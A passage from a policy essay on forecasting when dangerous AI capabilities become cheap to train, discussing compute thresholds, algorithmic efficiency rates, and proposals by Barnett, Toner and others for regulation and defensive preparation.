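A company whose business plan depends on cheap training loses more by relying on a date that is too early than on one that is too late, so it might choose the date by which access has a 90% chance. In the nine-combination forecast, which covers only training, the defender would plan for 1.1 years from now and the company for 4.6 years, or February 2028 and July 2031 if the forecast starts in January 2027. The defender also has to count released weights, which give a 62% chance of access within the first year, so February 2028 would be much too late.

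Some decisions shouldn't depend on a date of access. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that security policies respond to demonstrated capabilities, while policies on employment and education can wait for measurable economic effects. This approach is reasonable for gradual changes but works less well for defences that take years to build, because a capability may spread only months after it is demonstrated.

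### Compute thresholds

Regulators who use training compute to decide which models to supervise need to plan for capabilities becoming widely available early. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute considers how governments could keep the option of halting AI development. His plan would ban training runs above a compute threshold and monitor all large clusters of chips. Better algorithms undermine both measures, because dangerous models can eventually be trained below the threshold and then on clusters too small to monitor.

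Barnett cites rates of 3× to 60× a year. The table shows how much compute would be needed to repeat a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today.

| Time from now | 3× a year | 10× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² |
| 3 years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |

After three years of 3× annual reductions in required compute, the training run would take about 345 chips a full year at the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3. With 60× annual reductions, it would take one chip 16 days, if the model fitted in its memory. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) used the lower rate to estimate that a run needing 10,000 H100s would need about 1,000 two years later. At 60× a year, the same run would need three H100s after two years.

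The top of Barnett's range is probably too high for this purpose. It comes from Scher's catch-up rate, which includes distilled models. Barnett wants to prevent anyone from training the first catastrophically dangerous model, and nobody can distill that model until it exists. Rates nearer 3× to 10× therefore seem more suitable before that model is trained, and the faster rates afterwards. Barnett's plan would also restrict research that improves efficiency, which should slow the fall in training costs if governments can enforce the restriction.

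Barnett's case for acting early does not depend on the exact rate. Nobody knows in advance how much progress would make monitoring impossible, and Barnett considers both algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. A government can relax a threshold that proves too strict but can't recall published weights, and defenders plan for early dates because of the same asymmetry.

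Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan object to such restrictions in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They argue that restricting access gains a few months at most, that governments would need ever more control over research and publishing to maintain the restrictions, and that a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat them. Their argument is strongest against a permanent ban on widely useful models. Barnett's first steps, such as tracking chips and requiring developers to report capabilities, are less vulnerable to it because they are much less burdensome and would be useful even if governments never halted anything.

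*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews a different objection, that training compute is a poor measure of danger at any level. A model can become more capable by doing more computation when it answers, which adds nothing to its training compute. Fine-tuning, or further training on a specific task, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining. The review also quotes the researcher Hooker, who calls thresholds written into law "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

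Regulators could revise a compute threshold over time instead of keeping it fixed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests lowering it whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than before. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change its threshold without full parliamentary approval. Bertuzzi reports that, as of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to doing so, despite requests from experts and EU governments. IT之家 reports that Anthropic had backed 10²⁶ operations as a starting point in a Californian law, but has proposed 10²⁵ for large developers since June 2026.

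A tenfold cut in a compute threshold offsets 2.1 years of progress at 3× a year, one year at 10×, and less than seven months at 60×. A regulator can also use a probability forecast to help set the threshold in advance. If a capability takes 10²⁶ operations now and Ho's interval is right, it has a 10% chance of needing less than 2 × 10²⁴ a year from now. A regulator who wants 90% confidence that the threshold will still cover it would therefore choose about 2 × 10²⁴, a fiftieth of the current requirement.

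Such a low threshold would catch many harmless models. Kumar and Manning warn that even with a fixed threshold, the growing number of models above it could overwhelm regulators and burden more and more developers. Regulators could limit this by using compute only as a first filter, then applying costly rules to models that also score highly on tests of dangerous capabilities. McCandlish similarly argues that regulators should consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a training run.

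Limits on pretraining loss would avoid one of these problems: better algorithms weaken a limit on compute, but not a limit on loss, because loss measures the result of training. Kaplan describes a proposal by Pachocki under which developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. The other measurements would have to cover gains from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't reflect.

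### Using the delay to prepare

If a capability is going to spread anyway, society can use the time before it does to build defences. Pilz and colleagues call this time the "critical period", which runs from a leading developer's discovery of a harmful capability to its spread to malicious or irresponsible users. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argued that controlling which AI systems exist and who gets them becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that society should also learn to cope with these systems.

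In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the most advanced models from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Restricting chips can work for the most advanced models, because they keep needing more compute. But a fixed capability becomes cheaper to achieve every year, so the controls have to become steadily more intrusive. Toner compares this to a world in which nuclear weapons needed less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough and anyone with a plot of land came under suspicion.

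Toner therefore proposes treating the gap as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments could use it to help operators of critical infrastructure improve their security, to screen orders for synthetic DNA, and to stockpile protective equipment. According to Toner, developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of open versions, and forecasters can lengthen it by identifying a specific capability earlier.

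The combined forecast above gives a 62% chance of access within a year, so a year-long defensive programme that starts now has only a 38% chance of finishing first. If a programme takes 18 months and the capability spreads five months after its first demonstration, as happened with the Mythos models, defenders need to start 13 months before the demonstration. For defences that slow, earlier warning helps more than another month or two of restricted access.

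The Mythos case is also evidence against relying on such buffers. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* concludes that new models found more software flaws, and found them faster, but that repairs did not speed up to match. According to Lawfare, developers have to test each patch carefully because a faulty one can break the systems it is meant to protect, and the people who run those systems then have to test it again. Lawfare still considers restricted access valuable because it gives defenders a head start. But the length of the head start is a poor measure of protection, so a forecast should give the date when defences will be in place separately from the date when attackers gain access.

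Like Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan favour resilience over restriction, but they doubt that governments will make good use of the time they have to adapt. Resilience requires many agencies, companies and local bodies to act together, and they consider the US government's record on it underwhelming. Toner accepts that adaptation might be too slow if several dangerous capabilities arrived within a few years, or if a new technique suddenly made models already in circulation much more dangerous.

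Toner and Barnett disagree less than their titles suggest. Toner's argument excludes the risk of losing control of AI systems, which is a large part of what Barnett wants to prevent, and Toner supports short delays to the release of dangerous capabilities. The case for preparation is stronger when the risk is misuse of a capability that others can soon reproduce, because the falling cost of training makes long restrictions ineffective. But if a model could cause a catastrophe on its first release, the time before others can reproduce it may be of no use, so the date that matters is when someone can first train it.
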